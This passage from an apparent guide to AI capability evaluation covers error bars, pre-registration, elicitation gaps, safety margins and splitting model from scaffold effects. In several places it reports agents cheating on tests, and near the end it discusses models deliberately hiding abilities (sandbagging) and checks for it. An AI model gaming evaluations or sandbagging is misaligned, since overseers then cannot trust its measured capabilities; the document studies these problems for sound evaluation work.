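Repeated runs don't count as extra tasks, though. An evaluator with five runs of each of 50 tasks has 250 results, which would give a standard error of 3 points if they were independent. If the agent always solves half the tasks and never solves the others, the repeats add nothing, and the true figure is still 7 points. *evalci* (2026) cites work in which standard errors that allow for such clusters were more than three times the usual ones. Resampling by task gives a realistic error for the uplift:

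1. For each task, subtract the old scaffold's success rate from the new one's.
2. Draw 50 tasks at random from the 50, allowing repeats, and average their differences.
3. Repeat this several thousand times.
4. Take the range that contains the middle 95% of the averages as the confidence interval.

If several tasks come from the same software project, the evaluator should resample whole projects rather than individual tasks, because a scaffold that suits one of those tasks will probably suit the rest. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) gives formulas for paired and clustered standard errors that don't require resampling.

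An evaluator can test the whole procedure by comparing a system with itself, running the unchanged scaffold twice and analysing the second set of runs as if it came from a new scaffold. If repeated tests show a significant gain much more than one time in twenty, either the error bars are too narrow or something else changed between the runs. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) includes such a null test, and cites research that found the standard errors in typical evaluations to be 40–60% too small.

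### Registering the analysis in advance

These statistics assume that the evaluator didn't choose the analysis after seeing which one looked best. *PREP-Eval v1.0* (Carro, Burnell and colleagues) recommends depositing a time-stamped plan before collecting the data. The plan states the goals, method and analysis, and the final report explains every departure from it. For elicitation, the plan should also fix the development and test sets, the number of scaffolds that may reach the final test, the token budget, when a run may be repeated and how cheating will be handled.

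Hu and Tang's study shows the value of checking an early result. In exploratory runs with three repeats, self-rewriting appeared to make a model worse at classifying bank customers' questions. Most of that loss disappeared in the registered study, which used eight repeats and new test questions. Hu and Tang later added runs to another experiment after seeing its first results, and labelled the combined analysis exploratory.

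METR's standard method already counted cheating as failure, so METR had no need to choose a rule after seeing GPT-5.6 Sol's results. But the estimate depended so heavily on the rule that the 11-hour figure alone would have misled readers, and METR published all three figures.

### When the checks are too strict

Checks against false gains can also hide real ability. *Benchmarks as Software* reports an audit of Terminal-Bench 2.0 that found defects in 28 of its 89 tasks. After the auditors fixed them, scores rose by up to 12 points across 19 agents, but the ranking hardly changed. The defects would therefore have had little effect on a comparison between agents, though they would have led a test of the most each agent can do to underestimate some of them considerably.

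Rules can also be too strict. CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* describes an old CVE-Bench prompt that limited agents to the information and files they had been given. Human researchers routinely download a program's source code to study it, so the new prompt allows that but still forbids looking up analyses of the flaw. CAISI now runs coding tests fully offline. In cybersecurity tests, it lets agents install software and visit some approved websites, because they had used the internet for legitimate purposes such as reading documentation.

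METR worries that a developer who wants a low score could dismiss real successes as flukes. So its guidelines let evaluators change and rerun a task after a suspicious success only if the code clearly departs from the task description, or if people find the task much easier than before. METR also treats a large drop in the score after exclusions or reruns as evidence of gaming. These rules suit a ceiling test, but they bias the score upward. An evaluator measuring uplift should therefore apply the same standard of evidence to suspicious failures and suspicious successes.

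An unexpected solution should count if it achieves the task's real purpose and the relevant actor could use the same method outside the test. An agent that breaks into a server through a flaw the designers overlooked has shown that it can break into servers, provided real servers might have that flaw. Reading the flag from a leftover configuration file doesn't show this. Whether a solution counts can also depend on the claim being made. Flooding a server is evidence that an agent can take it offline, but not that the agent can exploit a particular vulnerability. Using a published walkthrough is fair if the claim is about attacking well-known flaws, but not if it is about new targets, which won't have one.

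If the instructions allowed a method that the claim excludes, the evaluator should correct the instructions and rerun every scaffold, because discarding only the runs that used the method would penalise the scaffolds that produced them. The person judging these cases shouldn't know which scaffold each came from. If the judgement remains doubtful, the report should give the score with and without the disputed runs.

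## Estimating how much capability testing has missed

Even a gain that passes every check shows only what one team got out of a model. The elicitation gap also includes whatever a more skilled, richer or luckier actor would have got. Evaluators can't measure that part directly, so they have to estimate it, and the available methods can produce very different estimates for the same model.

### Returning to an old model

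The most direct way to estimate how much a test missed is to retest the same model later with better methods. Suppose a model scored 40% in 2024 and scores 60% on the same tasks with 2026 methods. The first test missed at least 20 points, and possibly more, since later methods may raise the score further. This comparison works only if the solutions haven't leaked onto the web in the meantime and the developer still offers the old model.

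In 2024, METR did something close to this with GPT-4, using 195 fairly easy agent tasks that included programming, server repair and web research. In a simple agent, the raw pretrained model scored 5%. OpenAI's June 2023 release, which had gone through the company's post-training (all the training that follows pretraining), scored 30% in the same agent. METR then improved the agent by adding tools for browsing and editing files, and by having a second model, trained on 8,947 human ratings, pick the best of eight proposed actions at each step. These changes raised the score to 38%.

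One reassuring reading of these figures is that once a competent developer has trained a model to act as an agent, outsiders who put real work into scaffolds and tools add only a few points to its score. A modest margin above the measured score should then cover those gains. METR leaned tentatively towards this view, though it still expected substantial room for further gains.

On the other reading, an evaluator who tested only the raw model, which scored 5%, would have missed 25 points that further training later brought out. That is about as much as METR's best agent gained from replacing GPT-3.5 Turbo with GPT-4. Someone who obtains the weights of a raw or badly trained model could try to achieve the same gain. The last 8-point gain was not statistically significant, but each score had a margin of error of 6 points, so if the two errors were independent, the true gain could be anywhere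 from about zero to 16 points.

The study had biases in both directions. For some kinds of task, METR included only tasks on which a GPT-4 Turbo agent had shown some success, which may exaggerate the differences between agents of about that strength. METR also spent only a day or two on prompts for the raw model, so its 5% score is probably too low. On the other hand, METR could fine-tune GPT-4 only through OpenAI's public service, and it left out obvious techniques such as training on human demonstrations.

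Later results on scaffolds give more support to the reassuring view that testing has missed little capability. METR found no significant advantage for the commercial products Claude Code and Codex over its own scaffolds, and OpenAI's attempts to improve gpt-oss at hacking added only a few points. In both cases, the models already had extensive agent training and were tested on the kind of task developers train for.

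METR's 2024 agents each had 500,000 tokens per task, and their scores had levelled off by that point. AISI has since found no plateau between 10 million and 100 million tokens in its simulated network attacks. The 2024 agents may have had nothing more to gain from a larger budget, but their plateau did not predict how later models would perform. Reasoning models also showed that post-training could improve models further, at least in mathematics and programming, so the 30% figure from 2023 was far from final as a measure of what a developer could train into a model.

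### Compute-equivalent gain

A gain of 8 points on one benchmark may be worth more than a gain of 20 on another. To compare them, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, converted each gain into the extra training that would have had the same effect. The calculation has four steps:

1. Measure the score of a model trained with compute C, without the enhancement.
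2. Measure the score of the same model with the enhancement.
3. Estimate C′, the training compute a model would need to reach the second score without the enhancement.
4. Divide. The compute-equivalent gain is C′/C.

A hypothetical model trained with 10²⁴ operations scores 40% alone and 55% with a search tool. Two larger models from the same family, trained with 10 and 30 times as much compute, score 52% and 58% without the tool. Since 55% is halfway between those scores, interpolating on a logarithmic scale makes C′ roughly 17 times C, so the compute-equivalent gain is about 17. If the only larger model were the one scoring 52%, the evaluator could conclude only that the gain exceeds 10.

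Most of the published estimates are lower bounds of this kind. For example, Toolformer, a language model that could use a calculator and a search engine, beat GPT-3 on tests of facts and arithmetic. Davidson and colleagues estimated that GPT-3 had used 20 times as much training compute as Toolformer, so the gain from tools was equivalent to more than a 20-fold increase in training compute. On general question answering, the largest model Toolformer beat had used only about 7 times as much compute.

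| Enhancement | Compute-equivalent gain | One-time cost, as a share of training | Running cost, compared with before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solved examples in the prompt | over 26 on one language benchmark, less on others | none | 5–50 times |
| Asking for step-by-step reasoning | over 9 on many benchmarks | none | 10 times |
| Training to use a web browser (WebGPT) | over 13 on question answering | 0.01% | unchanged |
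| Search-based coding agent (LATS) | over 10 on HumanEval | none | 80 times |
| Choosing the best of 100 solutions with a trained checker | over 26 on a mathematics test | 0.05% | 200 times |
| Training to follow instructions (InstructGPT) | over 3,900 at following instructions, none on many language tests | 0.31% | unchanged |

The cost columns matter most for safety. Many of these enhancements cost less than 1% of the original training, so thousands of groups that could never train a frontier model could afford to add them. The importance of running costs depends on the use. Two hundred times the usual cost would make a consumer product too expensive to run, but it is a small expense for someone who needs one good answer.

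The size of the gains is less certain. Davidson and colleagues took all their scores from other papers and say they don't have high confidence in any single estimate. In the InstructGPT row, the same training helped as much as thousands of times more compute would on one kind of test and didn't help on others, whereas extra pretraining tends to help with nearly everything. A gain of 20 on arithmetic therefore doesn't make a model equivalent to one trained 20 times longer. Evaluators also can't multiply the gains together, because two enhancements may fix the same failures.

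Many models now also reason step by step unprompted, so a current baseline score already includes much of the gain that once came from prompting them to do so. Re-estimating C′ for a current agent would require testing a family of models with known training compute, all without the enhancement. Outsiders seldom have such a family, because leading developers rarely disclose how much compute they used and release only fully trained models. The range of 5 to 20 that AISI cites in its elicitation protocol still comes from this older literature.

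### Converting a gain into months

For current models, missed capability is easier to measure in time. If a capability doubles at a steady rate, an evaluator can estimate how long developers would have taken to produce the same gain by releasing better models. In AISI's tests, raising the token budget increased the cyber time horizon from about 2 to 14 hours, which is a sevenfold increase, or 2.8 doublings (log₂ 7). At AISI's doubling time of 4.7 months, this suggests that the small-budget test understated the models' capability by about 13 months of progress.

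The answer depends heavily on which doubling time the evaluator picks. AISI estimated 8 months in November 2025 and revised that to 4.7 months three months later. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded the new trend by a wide margin. The Decoder reports a later AISI estimate of 67 to 91 days at the original token limit. Lyptus Research, which tested models with the help of ten security professionals, found a doubling time of 5.7 months for models since 2024, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*.

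| Doubling time taken from | Doubling time | 2.8 doublings take |
|---|---|---|
| AISI, November 2025 | 8 months | 22 months |
| Lyptus Research, models since 2024 | 5.7 months | 16 months |
| AISI, February 2026 | 4.7 months | 13 months |
| AISI, later estimate | 67–91 days | 6–8 months |

All four rows use a limited token budget because the evaluator wants to know when a capped test would match today's uncapped result. AISI also found a faster trend at 50 million tokens, with a doubling every 40 to 50 days, but that trend describes how quickly the uncapped result is improving.

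Some doublings of the time horizon may also be harder than others. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises in step with the logarithm of the time a task takes humans. Difficulty barely rose between tasks of about 2 minutes and tasks of about 30 minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one therefore took much less improvement than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Outside the 2-to-30-minute range, the usual assumption held fairly well. This mildly supports a conversion that runs from 2 to 14 hours, although METR's tasks were mainly software tasks and AISI's were hacking exercises.

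Errors in the measured human times affect conversions into months less than they affect the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that a plausible systematic error in estimates of how long people take could move every horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but doubling times changed by less than 10% in all the variations tried. A conversion into months uses the ratio of two horizons, so an error that multiplies both by 2.3 cancels out, but one that grows with task length does not. For instance, if METR hired stronger people for the harder tasks, the long tasks would look shorter than they are. ErnestScribbler could not test for this without more data.

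Even if the trend were perfect, being "13 months ahead" would not make a model with a larger budget fully equivalent to one released 13 months later. The model with the larger budget spends up to 20 times as many tokens to get its result. The later model might get the same result cheaply and more reliably, and would probably be better at many other things. The conversion can help a planner estimate when an ability will become available to someone, but it is little help in estimating when that ability will be cheap.

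### The slope where testing stopped

An evaluator with only one model and one token budget can still see whether the score was rising when the budget ran out. Let y(cap) be the score at the full budget and y(cap/2) the score at half of it. The slope, in points per tenfold increase in tokens, is

(y(cap) − y(cap/2)) / log₁₀ 2

The score rises from 57% at 5 million tokens to 60% at 10 million, a slope of 3 / 0.301, or about 10 points for every tenfold increase in tokens. If the score kept rising at that rate, it would reach 63% at 20 million tokens and 70% at 100 million. An evaluator who knows the relevant actor could pay for 100 million tokens would then add 10 points to the reported 60%.

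The calculation needs no new runs, only a record of when each run first succeeded, but the result is very noisy. On 100 tasks with one run each, a 3-point rise means three runs succeeded during the second half of the budget. The 95% interval for three events in a hundred is about 0.6% to 8.5%, so the true slope could be anywhere from 2 to 28 points per tenfold increase in budget. Running each task five times helps, but less than five times as many independent results would, because the same few tasks tend to supply all the late successes.

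Some of the late successes may not come from the extra tokens. The jump after METR's reminder to submit, for example, would have come earlier with a smaller budget. Similarly, an agent that knows its budget and paces itself will have achieved less by the halfway mark than if it had been given half the budget from the start. Both effects make the slope look too steep. METR avoided the pacing effect in 2024 by not telling its agents how many tokens they had.

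A steep slope can flatten soon after the cap, once the remaining tasks are broken or need knowledge the model lacks. The more dangerous error is to assume that a flat curve will stay flat. Each task tends to need a minimum number of tokens, so a test made up of tasks that take 1 million and tasks that take 50 million will show a flat curve at 10 million and a jump much later. A flat slope therefore depends on the mix of tasks, and also on the scaffold. An agent that loses track of its work after several rounds of compaction will stop improving, and a scaffold that keeps better notes might make the curve rise again.

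AISI warns that its curves and plateaus could shift with larger samples. A slope measured on one model also may not carry over to the next. AISI found that, with 10 million tokens, GPT-4o (released in August 2024) completed an average of 1.7 steps of the 32-step network attack, while Claude Opus 4.6, released eighteen months later, completed 9.8. A larger token budget may help a model that reaches the tenth step much more than one that gets stuck on the second.

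Extrapolating one doubling beyond the cap is fairly safe, but at ten times the cap it becomes a guess. Running a small random sample of the unsolved tasks at ten times the budget takes more compute than extrapolating, but it measures the result directly.

### Letting another team try

An evaluator's own ideas limit all the estimates so far, and a second team brings different ideas. For example, Google DeepMind reported a score of 29% on InterCode-CTF, a set of hacking exercises at about high-school level, and another group later reached 72% with a specialised agent. In December 2024, Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies AI hacking, reached 95% with a plain ReAct agent, a planning prompt, ordinary tools and several attempts per task.

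The jump from 29% to 95% is only a rough measure of the elicitation gap, because DeepMind had tested its own early Gemini models, Palisade used OpenAI's, and the rules on attempts differed. Still, the result shows that a published score on a dangerous skill can be far below what a small team could get within the year using methods anyone could copy. InterCode-CTF is now too easy to measure what current models can do.

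In 2025 Palisade opened the work to the public by arranging for AI teams to enter two hacking competitions and offering bounties. The best AI teams finished in the top 5% of the first competition, which had about 400 teams, and the top 10% of the second, which had about 8,000. The bounties totaled $7,500, less than a month of one engineer's salary, and Palisade proposed them as a cheap addition to in-house testing.

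A high rank in a competition shows that somebody could build a strong hacking agent in 2025, but not how much an in-house evaluator would have missed, because no in-house team worked with the same models on the same tasks. The best of several entrants also benefits from luck. To estimate the gap, an evaluator would need to give an outside team the same model, development tasks and budget as its in-house team, then score both teams once on tasks neither has seen. This is harder with confidential models, which developers can't give to the public before release.

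Two teams' results can also give a rough idea of what both missed. Ecologists estimate the size of an animal population by catching, marking and releasing some animals, then counting how many marked ones turn up in a second catch. The same calculation can be applied to tasks. Suppose team A solves 50 tasks, team B solves 48, and 40 tasks are on both lists. If the two lists were independent, the model would be able to solve about 50 × 48 / 40, or 60, tasks. The teams have solved 58 between them, so they would have missed about two. In practice this estimate is too low, because both teams tend to solve the easy tasks and miss the hard ones. Teams that read the same papers and use the same scaffolds will also miss most of the same tasks.

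METR pooled results more crudely in November 2025. It imagined an agent that did as well on each task as the best real agent had done on that task. This composite had a time horizon of about 10 hours, compared with 2 hours 42 minutes for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, the newest model METR was testing. METR used the figure to show that the test could still register a much better agent. It didn't think any single agent could achieve 10 hours, because the composite includes every lucky run and perhaps some cheating.

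### Forecasting with weak and strong elicitation

A forecast of future models' capabilities needs an assumption about how hard people will work to elicit them. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark et al., 2025) made two forecasts, one fitted to scores with little elicitation and the other to the best scores, because better elicitation had raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score on SWE-bench Verified from 33% to 62%. Both forecasts used a model's release date to predict its general strength, as rated by people comparing chatbots' answers, and then used that strength to predict its benchmark score.

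The forecast for the start of 2026 was 54% with little elicitation and 87% with the best. The lower figure is below the 62% that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had already reached, so on this forecast, good elicitation in early 2025 raised scores more than waiting a year for better models would.

By the end of 2025, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had scored about 81% in the company's own testing and about 74% in the minimal mini-SWE-agent scaffold. The upper forecast was somewhat too high and the lower one was 20 points too low, so the gap was about 7 points instead of the expected 33. Developers had trained their models to do without much of what the elaborate scaffolds provided. OpenAI later reported that some models had also seen some of the test's solutions in training, which would raise scores in any scaffold. The forecasters had warned that their method ignored the recent gains from letting models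 reason for longer.

The two-curve approach is still useful because it keeps an evaluator from comparing a weakly elicited old model with a strongly elicited new one. But the gap between the curves is specific to one benchmark at one time. Developers have trained models less on messier work, such as running a small business, and people have built fewer good scaffolds for it, so the gap there may still be wide. A cautious evaluator could assume that a model can do as well on such work as on checkable tasks of similar length, and lower that estimate only if evidence supports doing so.

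### From an estimate to a margin and a date

A safety margin is the distance between the measured capability and the level at which a developer must act. It has to cover both the capability the test missed and any change in capability before the next test. For a line of models that a developer keeps improving, that change depends on how fast new models arrive. For a model whose weights are already public, it depends only on how fast other people's methods improve.

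With time horizons, the arithmetic is short. Let h be the measured horizon, m the factor by which a capable actor might exceed it, T the horizon at which the developer must act and D the doubling time for new models. The time left is

D × log₂(T / (m × h))

If h is 4 hours, m is 2, T is 32 hours and D is 3 months, two doublings remain and the developer has 6 months. But if testing takes a month, and the developer uses its models internally for two months before anyone outside tests them, the next test should start in 3 months. If m is 4, only one doubling remains and the next test should start at once. If m is 7, the factor AISI found on cyber tasks, the developer has less than three weeks instead of 6 months. Estimating m therefore deserves at least as much work as measuring the score, though it usually gets much less.

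For its report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR resampled its tasks many times and, for each sample, estimated the model's horizon and how fast the horizons of OpenAI's models had grown over the past years. It then projected each estimate forward, starting 60 days early in case OpenAI had been using a similarly capable model internally before the release. For April 2026, 97.5% of the projections were below 13 hours 25 minutes. Other reasonable methods mostly gave values under 20 hours, so METR used 20 hours as its working limit, about seven times the measured horizon. It judged that agents at that level would still be too unreliable to speed up AI research tenfold or to survive on their own against people trying to shut them down.

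That margin would have been thin if METR had tested with too few tokens, but it allowed 32 million per task and saw only modest gains beyond 5 million. It also tried Codex and a basic scaffold with compaction, and both seemed to do worse than its own scaffold. Counting cheating runs as successes and removing seven faulty tasks together raised the horizon to about 5 hours 15 minutes. None of these changes brought the estimate close to 20 hours. The analysis is a good example of how to check m, by shifting each doubtful assumption in the unfavourable direction and seeing whether the conclusion changes.

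A model may sometimes complete tasks much longer than its time horizon. METR (2026) models the chance of success on a task of length t as 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β), where h is the 50% horizon and β sets how quickly success falls off with length. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's 50% and 80% horizons, 2 hours 42 minutes and about 30 minutes, imply a β of roughly 0.8. The curve then gives the model about a 16% chance on a 20-hour task, which may be enough for an actor who can retry. If its 50% horizon grew to 13 hours 25 minutes, the chance would be about 42%. METR had few tasks long enough to check this. The model and an earlier version of it failed all ten of their combined attempts at two tasks that METR judged to need more than 20 hours, but that would happen about one time in six even if each attempt had a 16% chance of success.

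The projection held up, though with considerable uncertainty. In June 2026, two months after the projection's end date, METR put GPT-5.6 Sol at about 11 hours by its standard method, within the old limit. But the confidence interval ran from 5 to 40 hours, and the estimate depended heavily on how METR treated cheating. METR concluded that the model was probably not far ahead of its rivals, but based that conclusion on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores from OpenAI.

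Evaluators have not always retested by the date a margin implies. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists full reports on OpenAI's GPT-5 in August 2025, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025 and GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. The last gap was seven months, but the November projection covered only six. Between those two reports, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* added measurements of GPT-5.2, GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4 from February to April 2026. One measurement typically takes at least one to two weeks, so retesting every few months is feasible if the tasks are hard enough.

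The main obstacle is now a shortage of hard tasks. Since May 2026, METR has marked time horizons above 16 hours as unreliable with its current task set. In June, it ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks to find a quick upper bound, but could not find one without more hard tasks, though the results looked consistent with the existing trend (METR, 2026). For Mythos 5.1 in September, METR (2026) relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and an interview, and ran only a few tests of its own during ten working days of access. METR (2026) also drew on information from the developer for its November summary of Mythos 5.2, in which it saw a substantial step up on tasks with checkable answers. In the full title of METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues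 (2026) add that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

When measurements are this rough, developers can set an early-warning threshold below the level they consider dangerous and act when a model crosses it, but this works only if someone notices the crossing. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the models the company had on July 15 were low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the early-warning threshold. METR published the review on November 5, nearly four months later, after extensive access to private data. With a doubling time of four months, an evaluator would have to allow for almost a full doubling to cover that delay alone.

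### Why none of this gives an upper bound

Each method supports a conditional statement, such as "an actor with these methods and this budget would probably stay below 20 hours until April, if the trend holds", which is only as reliable as its conditions. Retesting an old model reveals what its first testers missed, but the result comes too late to help them and may not apply to the next model. Extrapolating from a slope assumes that the curve keeps its shape. A second team can prove that the first was wrong, but if it does no better, a third team still might. A trend holds only until someone finds a better training method, and METR said in 2025 that it could not rule out a break.

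Agreement between the methods is some evidence that the estimates are right, but less than it appears. If nobody has thought of a technique, estimates from the old model, the outside team and the forecast will all omit it and be too low. For a ceiling test, it is therefore safer to plan around the largest credible estimate than the average, and to bring the retest forward whenever a new scaffold or training method appears.

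If a model deliberately hid an ability, most of these methods would fail, because its scores, slopes and trends would all be misleading in the same direction. Experiments with password-locked models show that fine-tuning can often uncover a hidden ability, but an evaluator with only ordinary access cannot fine-tune the model. METR looked for signs of sandbagging in 81 records of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's reasoning and found none. It also asked OpenAI to confirm that the company had not suppressed the relevant capabilities and had shared any elicitation techniques known to improve performance drastically. METR could not independently verify the answers, and the assurance about techniques could cover only those that OpenAI had found by November 2025.

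## Deciding whether a jump comes from the model or the scaffold

A developer may report 70% on a benchmark where its previous model scored 50%, and disclose in a footnote that it also changed the scaffold. If the new scaffold produced the extra 20 points, anyone who still has the old model can probably get them too. If the new weights produced them, the old model is as limited as before. The gain may also depend on both, as when a developer trains a model to work in the developer's own scaffold. Testing both models with both scaffolds usually distinguishes these cases, which the two reported scores can't do.

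### Four runs instead of two

The evaluator starts by listing everything that differs between the two scores. The model and scaffold versions are obvious. The reasoning setting, tools, internet access, token and time limits, number of attempts, task list and grader are easier to miss. The evaluator then gives both sides the same tasks, budget and grader, and runs each model in each scaffold:

| | Old scaffold | New scaffold |
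|---|---|---|
| Old model | a | c |
| New model | b | d |

The model effect is the gain from changing only the model, which is b − a in the old scaffold and d − c in the new one. The scaffold effect is the gain from changing only the scaffold, which is c − a for the old model and d − b for the new one. The interaction, d − b − c + a, is how much more the new model adds in the new scaffold than in the old. When it is zero, the model and scaffold effects add up to the whole jump, d − a.

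When the interaction isn't zero, the split depends on which change comes first. Averaging over the two possible orders gives

average model effect = ½ [(b − a) + (d − c)]

average scaffold effect = ½ [(c − a) + (d − b)]

These always add up to d − a. The method is a small case of the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint gain among the parties that produced it.

A common token cap may cut off one scaffold but not the other, so the evaluator should check that neither one's score is still rising quickly at the cap. If the new scaffold was chosen because it scored best among many on these same tasks, part of its effect is also selection bias, and all four runs need fresh tasks.

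### CORE-Bench Hard

Each of the 45 tasks in CORE-Bench Hard gives an agent the code from a published paper. The agent must install the software it needs, run the code and answer questions about the results. The Princeton team behind the Holistic Agent Leaderboard built a standard scaffold for the benchmark, CORE-Agent, and in November 2025 reported that Claude Opus 4.5 had scored 42% with it. Nicholas Carlini then ran the same model in Claude Code and got 78%. Kapoor's *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)* (2025) describes how the team checked his result.

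The Princeton leaderboard, *CORE-Bench Hard*, supplies the other two scores:

| | CORE-Agent | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 51.1% (23 tasks) | 42.2% (19 tasks) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 42.2% (19 tasks) | 77.8% (35 tasks) |

Opus 4.1 leads the newer model by four tasks with CORE-Agent but trails it by 16 with Claude Code. Moving from Opus 4.1 with CORE-Agent to the newer model with Claude Code gains 12 tasks, or 26.7 points. Whether the model or the scaffold changes first, the first change lowers the score by 8.9 points and the second raises it by 35.6. Averaging over the two orders credits the model and the scaffold with 13.3 points each.

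That average is arithmetically correct but describes the results poorly, because neither change added 13 points in any actual run. The interaction, at 44.4 points, is larger than the whole jump. When this happens, the evaluator should publish all four scores and say that the gain needed both the newer model and the newer scaffold.

The reversal is less certain than it looks in the table, because each score comes from a single run. Even if Opus 4.1 solved every task that Opus 4.5 did with CORE-Agent, plus four more, chance alone would produce a split that uneven one time in eight. *CORE-Agent*, Princeton's results page for the scaffold, also lists both models at the "High" reasoning setting, where they tie at 42.2%. The 16-task gaps are much more certain, because chance would produce a gap that large only about one time in a hundred, whatever the overlap between the tasks solved. So Opus 4.5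 clearly beats Opus 4.1 in Claude Code, but shows no sign of doing so with CORE-Agent.

Extra spending doesn't explain the gain, because Opus 4.5 cost less with Claude Code ($87) than with CORE-Agent ($169). Both figures are at list prices, before any discount for repeated text.

The results were simpler for two smaller models from the same company. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 28.9% with CORE-Agent and 46.7% with Claude Code, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 37.8% and 62.2%. The interaction is only 6.7 points, or three tasks. Averaged across the two orders, the model accounts for 12.2 points of the 33.3-point jump and the scaffold for 21.1. These averages are reasonable summaries here because each change raised the score whichever was made first.

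Kapoor offers two possible explanations for the jump with Opus 4.5. Anthropic may have tuned its 4.5 models to work with Claude Code, or CORE-Agent's detailed instructions may have helped weaker models and hindered stronger ones. Deleting those instructions and rerunning both Opus models would test the second explanation. The leaderboard also has results from a third scaffold, the general-purpose HAL Generalist Agent, in which Opus 4.1 scored 35.6% and Opus 4.5 scored 33.3%. The newer model did not outscore the older one in either Princeton scaffold, which makes it less likely that CORE-Agent's instructions fully explain the jump.

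### Grading as a third factor

The Princeton team then corrected the grading. The numerical limits mentioned earlier had been too strict, and the automatic grader had also rejected valid answers to some vaguely worded tasks. The team checked Opus 4.5's answers on eight affected tasks by hand and accepted all of them. It also dropped one task whose dataset was no longer online. The score rose from 78% to 95%, or 42 of the remaining 44 tasks.

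Opus 4.5's score rose 53 points from its first result to its last, with no change of model. Changing the scaffold first added 35.6 points, and changing the grader then added 17.7. The gap between Opus 4.1's 51% and Opus 4.5's 95% reflects changes to the model, the scaffold and the grader.

A full comparison of two models, two scaffolds and two graders needs eight scores, and averaging the effect of each change means covering all six orders in which the three changes can be made. Princeton describes regrading only Opus 4.5's run in Claude Code, so five of the eight scores are available. Comparing the regraded 95% with any of the uncorrected scores would give one agent the benefit of a more lenient grader.

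The corrections only loosened the grading, so they could turn at most eight failures in any other run into passes. Opus 4.5 with CORE-Agent would then pass at most 27 of 44 tasks, or 61%, and Claude Code would still lead by at least 15 tasks. Opus 4.1's four-task lead in CORE-Agent is much less certain. Regrading could widen it to about twelve tasks or turn it into a deficit of about four, depending on which of the eight tasks each model had really solved.

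Kapoor reports that many of the errors surfaced only once a capable agent solved tasks by valid methods that the designers hadn't expected. The weaker runs therefore probably have fewer wrongly rejected answers. Researchers can check this by applying a grader to the saved answers, and the leaderboard offers the records of its runs for download. Because the model doesn't have to be run again, grading is usually the easiest of the three factors to complete.

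### Two setups for ARC-AGI-3

In ARC-AGI-3, an agent plays unfamiliar turn-based games and has to discover the rules and the goal itself. To score 100%, it must complete every level in no more actions than a human baseline. ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, tests models in two harnesses.

The Standard harness gives every model the same minimal interface, and the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness uses the developer's own memory features. For OpenAI's models, it preserves hidden reasoning between requests and compacts long conversations. The GPT-6 Astra scores below come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The other scores come from *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026), a news report on results that ARC Prize released on December 4.

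| Model | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | none reported |

In November, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz reported an earlier figure of 79% for Fable 5.2. Fable 5.2 leads GPT-6.2 Astra in the Standard harness on either figure.

The two scores for GPT-6 Astra also come from different reasoning effort settings, 62.7% from "max" and 99.9% from "high". When both harnesses use the same setting, the gap is 36 points at "max", 45 at "high" and 80 at "low", where the score rises from 17.5% to 98.0%. With its earlier reasoning preserved, the model scored between 96.7% and 99.9% at every setting, so extra effort mattered only when it had to keep working the game out again.

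OpenAI had already argued that the official setup was lowering its models' scores. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (Bigio and Sanders, 2026) explains that the official harness discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. Keeping the reasoning and compacting the history instead of cutting it raised Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%, with about a sixth of the output tokens.

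The Decoder compared that 38.3% with the 30.2% scored by Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. The two scores come from different models and harnesses, and probably from different games. Opus 5 had quadrupled the record, which suggests it was tested on ARC Prize's semi-private games, where Sol had scored 7.8%, rather than on the public ones, where Sol had scored 13.3%.

### Which score is fairer

ARC Prize defends the Standard harness as a like-for-like comparison between companies, and believes a future general intelligence should be able to solve the games under those conditions. A shared interface also keeps developers from choosing their own test conditions. The Provider Adapter preserves reasoning that ARC Prize can't read, so an outsider can't check what the model is relying on.

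OpenAI replies that a generic harness isn't neutral. It trained its models to have their past reasoning available, and its products provide that reasoning. A harness that discards it may lower one company's score far more than another's, even though the interface is identical. People playing the games also remember why they made their last move. OpenAI has an obvious interest in this argument, but ARC Prize's own runs support the factual part, since the adapter greatly raised scores while using fewer tokens on the games both harnesses solved.

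François Chollet, who created the ARC-AGI tests, acknowledged "a potential parity issue" when companies use different settings, The Decoder reports. He considers using different settings acceptable if companies clearly report the settings and the cost. ARC Prize now publishes both scores with labels.

The 100% is the relevant score for someone deciding whether to use GPT-6.2 Astra, or worried about what it can do, because any customer can turn on the settings that produced it. For comparing the two models, only Astra's 70.3% and Fable 5.2's 81.2% come from matched setups, and those scores partly measure how well each model performs without its earlier reasoning. The gap between Astra's 100% and Fable's 81.2% reflects the different setups as much as the models.

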